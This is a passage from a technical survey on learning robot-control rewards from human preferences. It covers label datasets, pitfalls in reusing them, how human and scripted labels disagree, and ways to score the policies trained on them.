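Suppose the original researchers numbered every step of a dataset with 1,000-step episodes, and a new user's loading program drops the last step of each episode. By position 500,000, the program has dropped 500 steps, so it fetches a segment about half an episode later than the one the annotator watched. The program reports no error, and the reward model trains on the annotator's judgement paired with the wrong segment.

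The first precaution is to fix the version of every dataset and software package. Yuan and colleagues used version 2 of D4RL's locomotion and AntMaze data and version 1 of its Adroit data. *WiseRL*, by the GitHub developer typoverflow (2024), is a library of offline preference methods that credits Preference Transformer for its locomotion datasets. Its instructions install Meta-World from a specific past revision and the robot simulator robosuite from a special branch. For Robomimic, users switch to version 0.2.0 to download the recordings and then switch back to the latest code.

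Reusing Yuan and colleagues' driving labels also requires the original trajectory files. The researchers recorded the trajectories themselves by training a medium-skill agent and an expert agent for each scenario, then collecting 800 trajectories from the first and 200 from the second. Retraining similar agents would produce different trajectories, and the labels would not apply to them.

Segment length can also cause silent errors. SMARTlab-Purdue's published command sets the length to 100 steps, which suits Kim and colleagues' labels, but Yuan and colleagues' locomotion clips last 200 steps. If a program reads only the first 100, it applies a judgement about four seconds of walking to just the first two. If the robot fell in the third second, the steps in which it walked well would get a poor label.

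Finally, the direction of the labels needs checking. Kim and colleagues' single number corresponds to the second number in Yuan and colleagues' pairs, so a program that reads the first number of each pair reverses every preference. This mistake doesn't lower accuracy on held-out labels, because those are reversed too. The policy may also still score well on a task like hopper-medium, where Li and colleagues got good results with flipped rewards.

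Rendering about 20 pairs and watching them alongside the answers is more reliable. A useful second test is to compare all the labels with scripted ones. If the two match about as often as random answers would, the positions are probably wrong. If they match far less often, the labels are probably reversed.

### Ties and reward scale

A standard reward model can train directly on tie answers, but other methods use a loss that requires one preferred and one rejected segment, as Taranovic and colleagues' does. Users of these methods have to drop the ties or change the loss. Dropping ties can remove a good part of a 100-query set, so a paper should report how many labels remain.

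Ties also affect how to read the results. The loss on each tie is at least 0.69, so even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.14 if 20% of the labels are ties. Losses are therefore not comparable between label sets with different shares of ties. Accuracy has a similar problem, because a reward model almost never predicts a probability of exactly 0.5. The simplest solution is to compute accuracy only on labels that are not ties and to report ties separately.

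The learned reward then needs rescaling, since its size depends on details unrelated to the task, such as segment length. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 in total reward between two segments, which is 0.014 per step for 100-step segments but 0.007 for 200-step segments. Yuan and colleagues also limit the output of their Markovian model for robot tasks to between −1 and 1, while Kim and colleagues set no limit. The extra weight IQL gives to better actions depends exponentially on the size of the rewards, so settings tuned for one scale may not suit another.

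Kim and colleagues rescale rewards before running IQL, but the formula in their paper is almost certainly a misprint:

$$\tilde r_t = T \times \frac{\hat r_t - R_{\max}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum episode length, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the returns of the best and worst recorded episodes. The formula subtracts the return of an entire episode from the reward for a single step. With $T = 1000$, $R_{\max} = 800$ and $R_{\min} = 300$, a step with a learned reward of 0.5 becomes −1,599, and a much better step with 0.9 becomes −1,598.2. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, such rewards would encourage the policy to fall early to avoid further penalties.

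The intended formula was probably $\tilde r_t = T\hat r_t/(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$. With this formula, the rewards for the two steps become 1.0 and 1.8, and the returns of the best and worst episodes differ by exactly $T$. Anyone reproducing the method should follow the released code instead of the printed formula. This rescaling does not determine the constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined, so tasks that can end early still need the check with a constant reward.

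### Holding out labels

Reward model settings, such as the number of training steps, are best chosen by testing on labels kept out of training. The expert sets are almost too small for this. If a model is right on 80% of queries and the test uses 20 labels, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better. With 400 labels, a fifth of a Uni-RLHF set, the standard error falls to 2 points. For a 100-query set, cross-validation makes better use of the data by dividing the labels into five groups, training five times with a different group left out for testing, and averaging the results.

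Large sets have a different weakness, overlap between clips. A Uni-RLHF locomotion set has 4,000 clips of 200 steps, or 800,000 steps in total. If the clips come from random positions in a million-step dataset and a fifth of the queries are held out, about 72% of the held-out clips share at least one step with a training clip, so accuracy on the held-out clips partly measures memorization of the training clips.

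Researchers can avoid this by splitting the recorded episodes first and keeping only queries whose two clips fall in the same group. An 80:20 split of episodes puts about 64% of random queries in the training group and 4% in the test group, and discards the remaining 32% because they have one clip in each. That leaves about 80 of 2,000 queries for testing. One compromise is to choose the settings with this strict split, then train the final reward model on all 2,000 labels.

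The number of labels can change a result. An and colleagues trained a transformer reward model and IQL on different numbers of labels for hopper-medium-replay. With 200 labels, the robot learned to stand still. For walker2d-medium-replay, they used only 100 of the 500 available labels because they found that enough for reasonable performance. Two papers that cite the same label set may therefore have trained on different amounts of it, so a fair comparison must use the same queries from that set.

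### Many papers, few annotators

The expert labels have been influential for such a small set. An and colleagues tested a new method on them, and SMARTlab-Purdue and typoverflow built software around Kim and colleagues' code or data. When several papers report that transformer reward models do well on these sets, their results are not fully independent, because they rely on the same few people's answers. If those people marked down a flipped ant more harshly than others would, every later result based on their labels reflects that preference.

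The labellers also invented the methods being tested. Kim and colleagues labelled the queries on which they evaluated their transformer reward model, and An and colleagues did the same for HalfCheetah and Kitchen. There is no sign that this influenced their answers, and expertise helps when labelling control tasks, but labels from people with no stake in a method are better evidence that it works.

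Repeated tuning on the same labels also biases the results. If a researcher tries 20 equally good variants of a method, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 9 points above the true average. Retraining with new random seeds corrects only part of this bias, because every run uses the same 100 labels. A variant that happens to suit those labels will keep its advantage in each run but may lose it with a different 100.

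The existing releases offer a partial remedy that requires no new labels. Twelve D4RL datasets have both expert labels and Uni-RLHF crowd labels: four from AntMaze, four from Hopper and Walker2d combined, two from HalfCheetah, and the two pen datasets. A researcher can tune a method on one set of labels and run it once, unchanged, on the other. The rubrics are similar, so this cannot reveal a fault that both share, but it does test the method on different clips labeled by different people.

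A paper can also cite a human-labelled set without using the human answers. Luu and colleagues took their D4RL queries from Kim and colleagues' release, but their main experiments start from ten scripted labels and extend them automatically to thousands of other pairs. SMARTlab-Purdue's program uses human labels only if the user turns that setting on. The citation shows where the clips came from, but readers need the experimental details to confirm who judged them.

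## Where human labels and scripted labels disagree

The benchmark recordings include the task reward for every step, so anyone can compute a scripted label for a query that a person has answered. Label matching, the share of queries on which the two labels agree, is the most direct measure of how well scripted labels can replace human ones. It doesn't show which label is right when they differ. A mismatch can come from a careless annotator, something the reward leaves out, or a difference between the two segments that is too small to see.

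### How often the labels match

Kim and colleagues compared their own expert labels with scripted labels for the same clips. They described the disagreement as "quite high" on all their tasks and concluded that tests with a scripted teacher can be misleading.

In the first round of the Apple study, participants judged the same 173 usable pairs of clips as examples of standing, walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label matched the scripted label on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Agreement was therefore clearly lower for running than for the other two tasks, but the difference between standing and walking could be due to chance.

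Some of the mismatch comes from ties. Apple's scripted teacher gives a tie only when two sums are exactly equal, which never happened. The crowd often chose "equal", and each of those labels counts as a mismatch. If 20% of the crowd's labels were ties, a matching rate of 58% would mean that 72.5% of the other labels matched. But ties were about equally common on all three tasks, so they don't explain why the matching rate was so much lower for running.

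Metcalf and colleagues suggest that labels match more often on easier tasks. This is doubtful, because standing is the easiest task for the learning algorithm, yet it did not have the highest match rate, and over the later rounds it had the lowest of the three. A simpler explanation for the first round is that the clips showed an untrained body flailing about. No clip looked like running, so people had to decide for themselves which came closest.

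### A fall at the end of a clip

The Walker2d rubrics rank a steady robot above one that is about to fall, but a fall that begins in the last moments of a clip barely changes the task reward.

The table compares three invented clips of 100 steps each. In two, a fast robot is toppling as the clip ends, and in the third, a slower robot walks steadily throughout. The last column gives the score from B-Pref's short-sighted teacher, which multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that follows it.

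| Clip | Reward per step, steps 1–90 | Reward per step, steps 91–100 | Plain sum | Short-sighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, slows down as it topples | 5 | 2 | 470 | 30.5 |
| Fast, topples at full speed | 5 | 5 | 500 | 50.0 |
| Slower and steady | 4 | 4 | 400 | 40.0 |

The ordinary scripted teacher ranks both toppling robots above the steady one, while an annotator who follows the rubric ranks them below it. Kim and colleagues show a real query of this kind from walker2d-medium-replay, in which the scripted teacher's label did not account for a fall.

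The short-sighted teacher gets one of the two comparisons right. The last ten steps carry about 65% of its weight, so it ranks the steady robot above the one that slows down. It still prefers the robot that topples at full speed, and no other weighting would change that, because this robot earns more than the steady one at every step. It can therefore match an annotator's dislike of falls only when the fall has already reduced the reward. It also gives almost no weight to a stumble near the start of a clip, which a person may well remember.

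### An upside-down ant near the goal

Kim and colleagues give another example from the large AntMaze. In one clip, the ant is closer to the goal but has flipped over, while in the other it is further away but has not flipped. The scripted teacher preferred the flipped ant, and the human annotator preferred the other one. The human's choice follows the rubric, which ranks an ant lower if it has fallen, hovers or moves away from the goal, even if it is nearer. The choice also makes sense as a prediction, since an ant on its back is unlikely to reach the goal.

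Kim and colleagues explain the scripted label by the flipped ant's shorter distance to the goal. But they also describe AntMaze's reward as sparse: the ant receives a reward only within a fixed distance of the goal. If neither ant was that close, both reward sums were zero and distance made no difference. The scripted teacher may have used a different reward based on distance or broken a tie arbitrarily, or the flipped ant may already have reached the goal area.

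Arbitrary tie-breaking could greatly reduce agreement between human and scripted labels on sparse-reward tasks. Suppose neither clip contains any reward in 80% of queries, and the script picks a winner at random each time. Even if people chose the higher-reward clip in every other query, the labels would match on only 60% of queries. Most of the mismatch would then come from missing information in the scripted labels rather than from differences of opinion.

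People can judge such clips because they see where the ant is heading. In another AntMaze query from Kim and colleagues, the human label reflects the ant's direction and the scripted label does not. Robomimic's tasks also have sparse rewards, so a gripper carrying the can towards the bin gets the same zero reward as one moving through empty air, although a viewer can tell which is making progress. Under the Robomimic rubric, annotators first check whether the arm grasps the object, then how far the object moves.

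### Differences that people cannot see

Sometimes the scripted teacher has better information. It detects any difference in summed reward, however small, while people have to estimate speed by eye and can't see how much force the motors apply.

When two clips differ only slightly in speed, people will often call a tie or guess. B-Pref can imitate this seemingly random error by calling a tie when the reward sums differ by less than a threshold, and by choosing more randomly when they are close. Effort that annotators can't see produces consistent disagreement instead. Suppose one walker earns 3.0 per step for speed and loses 0.5 for effort, while another earns 2.8 and loses 0.1. The scripted teacher prefers the second walker, 2.7 to 2.5, but annotators who see only that the first is faster will choose it nearly every time.

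*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) proposes another way to learn from preferences. It argues that the instructions for Kim and colleagues' labels closely match the benchmark rewards, because both favour speed and stability on Hopper. It therefore uses correlation with the task reward to measure how well a learned reward follows the labels.

This argument allows for frequent disagreement, because a rubric and a reward can value the same qualities and correlate well over a large dataset but still rank many pairs differently. The rubric puts stability first regardless of distance, while under the reward, extra speed can make up for an approaching fall. Correlation with the task reward is therefore an unfair test, because a model that correctly learned from people to penalise the start of a fall would score worse on it.

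### Judging by regret

In the walker and ant examples, annotators consider what the robot will be able to do after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They argue that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal behavior, rather than by the reward it collected.

The rule changes the result for the walkers, and the steady robot now wins easily. Suppose each clip starts with 700 steps left in the episode, and an ideal controller could earn 5 per step, or 3,500 in total. The steady robot earns 400 and ends upright with 3,000 still available, so its regret is 100. The robot that topples at full speed earns 500, but if the fall is unavoidable it may collect only 10 more, which makes its regret 2,990.

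When outcomes involve luck, Knox and colleagues measure the quality of each decision:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward an ideal agent could expect from the current state, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it could expect after taking the recorded action. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, but the summed reward is higher if the ticket wins.

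This difference affects what a reward model can learn. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Error-free labels based on the sum of rewards are the same in both cases, because they always rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss. A reward model therefore can't learn from them which prize justifies the gamble. It can learn this from labels based on regret, which rank the better decision higher even when it turns out badly.

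To test the rule on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They measured how well each rule predicted these answers with the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

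| Rule | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the route that improved the vehicle's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Start and end positions therefore influenced their answers separately from the reward collected. Rewards learned with the regret rule also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the summed-reward rule when training sets had roughly 20 to 90 labels. With several hundred labels, both rules always produced near-optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward rule, whose policies did worse than random movement without that batch.

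The evidence supports the regret rule more than the sum rule, but neither predicts individual answers well. With a loss of 0.57, the regret rule gives the observed answer a probability of about 57% on a typical query, compared with 54% for the sum rule. Ties account for some of the remaining loss. The study also covers only one grid world, whose rewards people already knew. Later experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that training and question wording can move labels towards either rule, so some disagreement with scripted labels depends on how researchers collect the human labels.

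The regret rule also assumes that people imagine a perfect agent continuing from the end of the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) instead proposes that labels depend on what the annotator believes the agent can do. Someone who overestimates the agent may prefer a risky action that the agent can't carry out safely. In the walker example, suppose a perfect controller could recover from the lean and lose only 20 points. The regret of the fast clip would then be 20, less than the steady robot's 100. An annotator who expects a recovery should choose the fast robot, and one who has watched it fall repeatedly should choose the steady one.

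*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that regret and summed reward agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, without random events. Much of the disagreement about the future therefore comes from cutting recordings into short clips. Showing whole episodes would remove it, but each label would then cover many more steps.

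### Why random errors are a poor substitute

Researchers who can't collect human labels often add errors to scripted ones. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists form, scarcity and noise as three ways human labels differ from its computed ones. Its experiments imitate only the noise, and none of the three covers people whose preferences differ from what the reward measures. A 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues (not the Preference Transformer team) also altered 16% or 28% of its simulated users' labels to make them more like real ones.

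Kharyal and colleagues show mathematically why the type of error matters. Their method learns from ratings of single clips, and when the errors are random, it fits the average rating each clip would receive. It can recover the right order even if individual ratings are often wrong, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. A consistent difference of taste shifts those averages, so more data can't remove its effect.

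*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that agents trained on human labels did worse than agents trained on synthetic ones, and that human annotators got 5% to 10% of labels wrong. To test whether random mistakes explained the gap, the researchers added them to synthetic labels. Error rates in the same range had little effect in most games, though they did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explained only part of the gap. The rest could come from the pattern of the human mistakes or from practical differences in how people gave feedback.

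Mistakes at a fixed rate, like those in B-Pref, can't explain how often Apple's majority votes differed from the scripted labels. If every annotator gave the scripted label with the same probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise, and the two answers were equally common, Fleiss' kappa would be $(2p-1)^2$. The first-round kappa of about 0.1 would then imply that $p$ is about 0.66, and a majority of fifty such annotators would match the scripted label on about 99% of queries. The actual rates were 58% to 75%.

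Guessing on close pairs explains the first round better than the later ones. Fifty people who can't tell two clips apart will produce an arbitrary majority, but by the eighth round, people agreed with one another most on standing, the task where their labels matched the scripted ones least. If they had been applying the task reward with occasional slips, greater agreement should have brought their labels closer to the scripted ones. The comparison is imperfect because the clips differed between tasks, but it suggests that the crowd shared a standard that the reward did not capture.

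The human study by Kharyal and colleagues gives similar but less clear evidence. Eight people rated clips of Hopper, Reacher (in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target), or both. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, and used between 4 and 12 rating levels. The instructions probably caused some of these differences. The Hopper instructions ranked an immediate fall lowest, followed by a brief attempt to stand, a single hop, and several hops. The Reacher instructions favoured slow, controlled movement and staying near the target. Kharyal and colleagues attribute the differences to preferences that the reward misses, but an inconsistent rater would produce the same pattern. In any case, policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

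In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 18 users to compare how human and simulated teachers chose between clips and how the resulting agents behaved. They argue that the comparison matters because no simulated teacher exists for a real problem that nobody has solved. Each user took part in only one condition, so a sample of 18 can reliably detect only large differences.

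Lee and colleagues' simulated errors can reproduce some of what people do, including ties, guesses on close pairs and a dislike of falls that have already slowed the robot. But they are all based on the task reward, so they can't penalise anything the reward leaves out. The 2026 simulated users avoid this limit because each one scores clips on three behavioural qualities using its own weights. They can disagree with one another consistently, but only about qualities the researchers included.

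Asking the same people the same queries twice, some days apart, would separate random errors from real differences. If a person repeats 90% of their answers and their errors are independent, each answer differs from their settled view only about 5% of the time. If they also match the scripted teacher on 70% of queries, their settled view must differ from the scripted label on about 28% of queries, so random errors would explain very little of the disagreement. Apple's data can't be used for this test because its platform never let anyone answer the same query twice.

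## Scoring a policy trained on human labels

Although human and scripted labels often disagree, nearly all of these studies score the trained policy by the task reward. The annotators followed a rubric, and satisfying that rubric can lower a policy's score.

Suppose a walker trained on scripted labels earns 5 points per step for 1,000 steps, while one trained on human labels walks more steadily but earns 4 points per step. If an expert's return is 5,000 and a random policy's is zero, the normalised scores are 100 and 80. Careless labels could also produce an 80, so the score alone doesn't show whether the lower return comes from a steadier walk or from careless labelling.

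The conflict is smaller on tasks where a fall ends the run, because falling lowers the score for the whole episode, though not the score for a short clip. The task reward is least reliable for bad form that a robot can keep up indefinitely, such as walking on one leg.

### The case for the task reward

Kim and colleagues justify their scoring in a footnote, saying they measured performance by the task reward, as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017, because their annotators were experts who knew robotics and reinforcement learning. This is reasonable to the extent that the reward measures what the experts prefer, such as fast forward movement without falls. But the experts' labels often differed from the scripted teacher's, partly because the experts noticed falls and flips that the teacher's labels did not reflect. Their expertise is therefore a good reason to trust their labels, but a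 weak reason to grade the resulting policy by the reward they disagreed with.

The defence also doesn't apply to crowd labels. Yuan and colleagues scored their D4RL policies the same way and list this as a limitation, because a real application may have no predefined reward. They call measuring human intentions an important direction for research.

A policy can also score well while behaving wrongly. In the Apple study, Metcalf and colleagues trained a simulated walker on crowd labels for walking. Over the later part of training, it earned about 80% as much task reward as a policy trained directly on that reward. Their published frames show it with both feet off the ground, so it was running. In the frames for the running task, the researchers could not tell whether both feet ever left the ground together. If they didn't, the policy trained to run was technically walking.

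The Control Suite's walking reward sets a minimum speed but no maximum, so a policy that runs instead of walking can earn the full reward. The frames show only one example per task, and they don't reveal whether the crowd preferred running or the reward model exaggerated a preference for speed. Anyone could have spotted the problem by watching the video, but not from the score.

### Success rates and several indicators

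On Robomimic's tasks, Kim and colleagues reported how often the arm lifted the cube or put the can in the bin. This success rate is easy to interpret and close to what the annotators were looking for, since their rubric favoured grasping the object and then moving it. However, these tasks reward only success, so the success rate measures the same thing as the task reward and does not reflect a gentler grasp or a smoother path.

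Success rates are also noisy. Kim and colleagues tested each policy 50 times, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. On the can task with six operators' data, policies trained with their transformer reward model and human labels succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for policies trained with the task reward. With eight training runs per method, that gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

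Yuan and colleagues used several indicators to compare driving policies trained with IQL on crowd labels with those trained with IQL on a hand-written reward. The reward has eight components, including +20 for reaching the goal and −40 for a collision. Discomfort in the table is the sum of linear and angular jerk, which measure how abruptly the car's acceleration and turning change, so lower is better.

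| Task | Success, hand-written → crowd | Average speed, hand-written → crowd | Discomfort, hand-written → crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.53 → 0.70 | 9.75 → 10.04 | 7.10 → 6.98 |
| Cruising | 0.71 → 0.62 | 13.65 → 12.61 | 1.85 → 1.84 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 → 0.80 | 13.84 → 13.90 | 0.95 → 0.86 |
| Average | 0.70 → 0.71 | 12.42 → 12.19 | 3.30 → 3.23 |

The average success rates are almost identical, but the crowd-trained policy did much better on the left turn and worse on the other two tasks. Under the rubric, reaching the end without a crash came first, and speed also counted. The policy improved on both in the left turn, so the crowd labels clearly helped on that task. When cruising, it was both slower and less successful, so the annotators' priorities don't justify its lower success rate. A single score could not have distinguished a worse policy from one with different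 priorities.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that human feedback produced a more conservative driver that followed the rules more closely. Their example is a left turn in which the crowd-trained car waits for the vehicle ahead, while the other policy's car hits it. The table gives this conclusion little support, because the crowd-trained policy was clearly slower only when cruising, and the differences in discomfort are within the variation between the three training runs. Comfort also wasn't in the rubric. Collision rates and time spent in the target lane would have been better tests, since both are in the cruising and cut-in rubrics.

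### Showing the finished policies to people

People can also judge the finished policies directly. Kim and colleagues had evaluators do this on the four AntMaze tasks. An evaluator watched two anonymised recordings of agents trained with different reward models and chose the better one. Over 40 sets of trials, evaluators preferred agents trained with the transformer reward model to those trained with either of the two older types.

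The authors designed the transformer model, labelled the training data and evaluated the policy themselves. Anonymous recordings prevent deliberate favouritism, but the result shows only that the policy pleased the people whose preferences it had learned. The sample was also small. With 40 independent comparisons, one method would need at least 27 wins for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

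Evaluators also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally badly, which makes the better method's lead look larger. On AntMaze large-play, the agents reached the goal in about 42% of trials with the transformer model and 24% with the Markovian one. If these outcomes are independent, both agents fail in 44% of pairs, and only the transformer agent succeeds in 32%. If evaluators skip every double failure, only the transformer agent succeeds in 57% of the remaining pairs, and only the Markovian agent in 25%. Most votes would then reflect which agent reached the goal, which the success rate already measures. Only the other 18%, in which both agents succeed, would test which route or gait people prefer.

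Yuan and colleagues' attribute experiment asked people a narrower question. It used their labels comparing walker clips on five attributes, including "humanness", or resemblance to human movement. A model learned to rate each clip from 0 to 1 on every attribute. A user then sets a target for each attribute, and the program labels the clip with ratings closer to the target as better:

$$\lVert \hat\zeta(\sigma) - v \rVert_2$$

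Here $\hat\zeta(\sigma)$ is the list of ratings for clip $\sigma$, $v$ is the list of targets, and the clip with the smaller distance is preferred. Suppose the targets are 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for torso height. A clip rated 0.8 and 0.4 has a distance of 0.14, while one rated 0.9 and 0.9 has a distance of 0.40, so the slower clip is preferred. These computed labels train a reward model that takes the targets as an additional input, and one policy can then follow different targets.

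This design makes some checks simple. Yuan and colleagues changed the targets every 200 steps of a 1,000-step run, and the walker's measured speed and torso height changed accordingly. Humanness can't be measured directly, so they recorded the walker with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and asked five people who didn't know the targets to pick the most and least human-like videos. All five picked the intended video as most human-like, and four picked the intended one as least.

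Five people guessing at random would all pick the intended video about once in 243 attempts. However, everyone watched the same three recordings, so the test shows that people agree about these videos but is weak evidence of how reliably the policy follows its targets. The most human-like walker of the three also may not look very human.

### Behaviours with no task reward

Another approach is to train a behaviour that the benchmark's reward doesn't describe. Kim and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper to do a double backflip with 300 human queries, in three rounds of 100, as the agent trained online. The agent failed to learn the trick with a Markovian reward model, probably because the robot can be in the same position during its first and second rotations. A Markovian model may not be able to distinguish the two rotations, while the transformer model can keep track of them.

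Yuan and colleagues' walker, which learned to do front flips from 200 labels, is another example. After 20,000 steps of exploration, the program sent annotators 20 random pairs every 10,000 steps and retrained the reward model after every 50 new labels.

These demonstrations avoid the circularity of the benchmark scores. There was no suitable task reward to imitate, so the flips must have come from what people asked for. But the evidence is frames and selected videos, with no success rates. Those would be easy to add, even for a behaviour that is hard to reward step by step, because the simulator records the torso's rotation. Researchers could report the share of jumps that include two full turns and a landing, over several training runs.

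### Real robots

Outside simulation, there is usually no task reward to score a policy with. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a real robot arm on four household tasks using preferences along several axes, such as speed, hygiene and careful placement. They argue that a single overall preference is often ambiguous. For example, one recording might show the robot picking up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another might show it using a spatula but dropping the toast.

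Their method works as follows:

1. Annotators watch two full recordings side by side and choose the better one on each axis. Training ignores ties.
2. A vision-language model learns to score recordings on any axis named in words, using a Bradley-Terry loss for each axis.
3. The policy trains on recordings with their scores written into the instruction, such as "speed: 0.5".
4. At test time, a user asks for high scores on the axes that matter.

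In the toast-plating task, annotators named their own axes. They compared 295 pairs and used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Labeling a pair took nearly three times as long as giving a single overall preference, but annotators gave about five labels per viewing, so each label took a little over half as long.

The table shows success rates over 20 trials per method. The "more labels" baseline had roughly as many overall preferences as the new method had axis preferences, except for folding shorts, where matching that number would have cost too much.

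| Task | Several axes | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more labels | Imitation plus successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Plating toast | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Folding shorts | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The bowl task somewhat exaggerates the advantage. The baselines could not take a user's choice of bowl into account, so they placed the cube almost at random among the three. Without this task, the difference is still large, with the new method averaging 0.73 and the best baseline 0.40. The toast result is especially convincing, but the gap on folding shorts (11 successes against 6) could be due to chance.

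Success is also less clear-cut here than in a simulator. The standard errors for setting a table are about half what 20 all-or-nothing trials would give, so the judges probably gave partial credit. Torne and colleagues don't report who the judges were. They also measured how often the robot got the formality of the table setting wrong, which is closer to what annotators asked for. This error rate fell to zero over successive rounds of training.

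Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) built RoboArena, a system for comparing policies on real robots across seven universities. A server assigns two policies to an evaluator, who doesn't know which ones they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, choose the better one and explain why.

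The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. After each comparison, evaluators also scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. To rank the policies, Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for tasks of different difficulty:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\left(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\right)$$

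Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is a policy's overall ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of task group $t$, $\psi$ is a policy's particular strength on that group, and $\nu_t$ is the group's share of comparisons. Each product resembles the chance that A succeeds and B fails. The product is only 0.095 if their chances of success are 95% and 90%, but 0.42 if they are 70% and 40%. Very easy and very hard tasks therefore provide little evidence about which policy is better.

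Preference-based rankings became accurate within about 100 comparisons, and they matched the ranking from all 4,284 trials better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. However, the full ranking used average progress scores, so this check shows how well preferences predict progress but not whether they capture anything else.

In their individual answers, evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. They did not test how well the system withstands evaluators who deliberately give misleading answers.

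RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions by a July 2026 release, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). NVIDIA uses RoboArena's rankings as a real-world check on a simulated benchmark. *RobotArena ∞* (2026) collects the same kind of judgement in simulation by having crowdworkers compare recordings of policies in digital copies of real scenes. This is close to what the D4RL studies would need, since their simulators can already produce the videos.

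### A rule for reporting

Studies that train on human labels should report at least one measure based on the rubric, scored by people who did not provide the labels. The task reward is still worth reporting because it allows comparison with earlier papers.

For Walker2d, new evaluators could read the annotators' rubric and compare recordings of a policy trained on human labels with recordings of one trained on the task reward, without being told which is which. The recordings should come from several training runs and show whole episodes or randomly chosen stretches, with the left and right positions shuffled. When both policies fail, evaluators should mark a tie instead of skipping the pair, and the paper should report how many such pairs there were.

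About 200 independent comparisons without ties would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60 to 40. If each comparison shows two 10-second recordings side by side, viewing them all would take a little over half an hour, which several evaluators could share.

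## Human against scripted labels with the method held fixed

The task reward is an imperfect measure of a policy trained on human labels, but it allows a controlled comparison. Researchers can keep the dataset, reward model and learning algorithm the same, replace scripted labels with human ones, and measure how much the score changes. Yuan and colleagues published such a comparison in 2024, covering 24 D4RL datasets, three offline algorithms and two reward models, with three training runs for each combination.

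### Scores with scripted and crowd labels

In the table, the number before each arrow is the average normalised score with scripted labels, and the number after it is the average with crowd labels. The "task reward" rows give the baseline, which is the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Algorithm and reward | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Adroit hand (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, task reward | 81.6 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
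| IQL, Markovian model | 73.7 → 73.3 | 58.9 → 55.9 | 53.5 → 49.3 |
| IQL, transformer model | 69.9 → 69.1 | 57.7 → 56.1 | 55.4 → 54.1 |
| CQL, task reward | 78.3 | 50.7 | 2.1 |
| CQL, Markovian model | 50.9 → 50.1 | 29.3 → 37.1 | 42.4 → 40.2 |
| CQL, transformer model | 52.1 → 55.7 | 45.6 → 50.1 | 41.6 → 42.2 |
| TD3+BC, task reward | 76.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| TD3+BC, Markovian model | 74.8 → 51.9 | 28.4 → 23.8 | 2.6 → 1.8 |
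| TD3+BC, transformer model | 63.3 → 71.8 | 21.6 → 25.4 | 5.4 → 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted labels in most environments, and also with well-designed task rewards. On locomotion with IQL, the claim about scripted labels holds up well. Replacing the true reward with one learned from scripted labels lowers the score by about 8 points, and switching from scripted to crowd labels lowers it by only another 0.4. With CQL and the Markovian model, the corresponding drops are 27 points and less than 1 point. Most of the loss with these two algorithms therefore comes from learning a reward from comparisons, not from using crowd labels. The 27-point drop also means that CQL's learned rewards are not competitive with the task reward.

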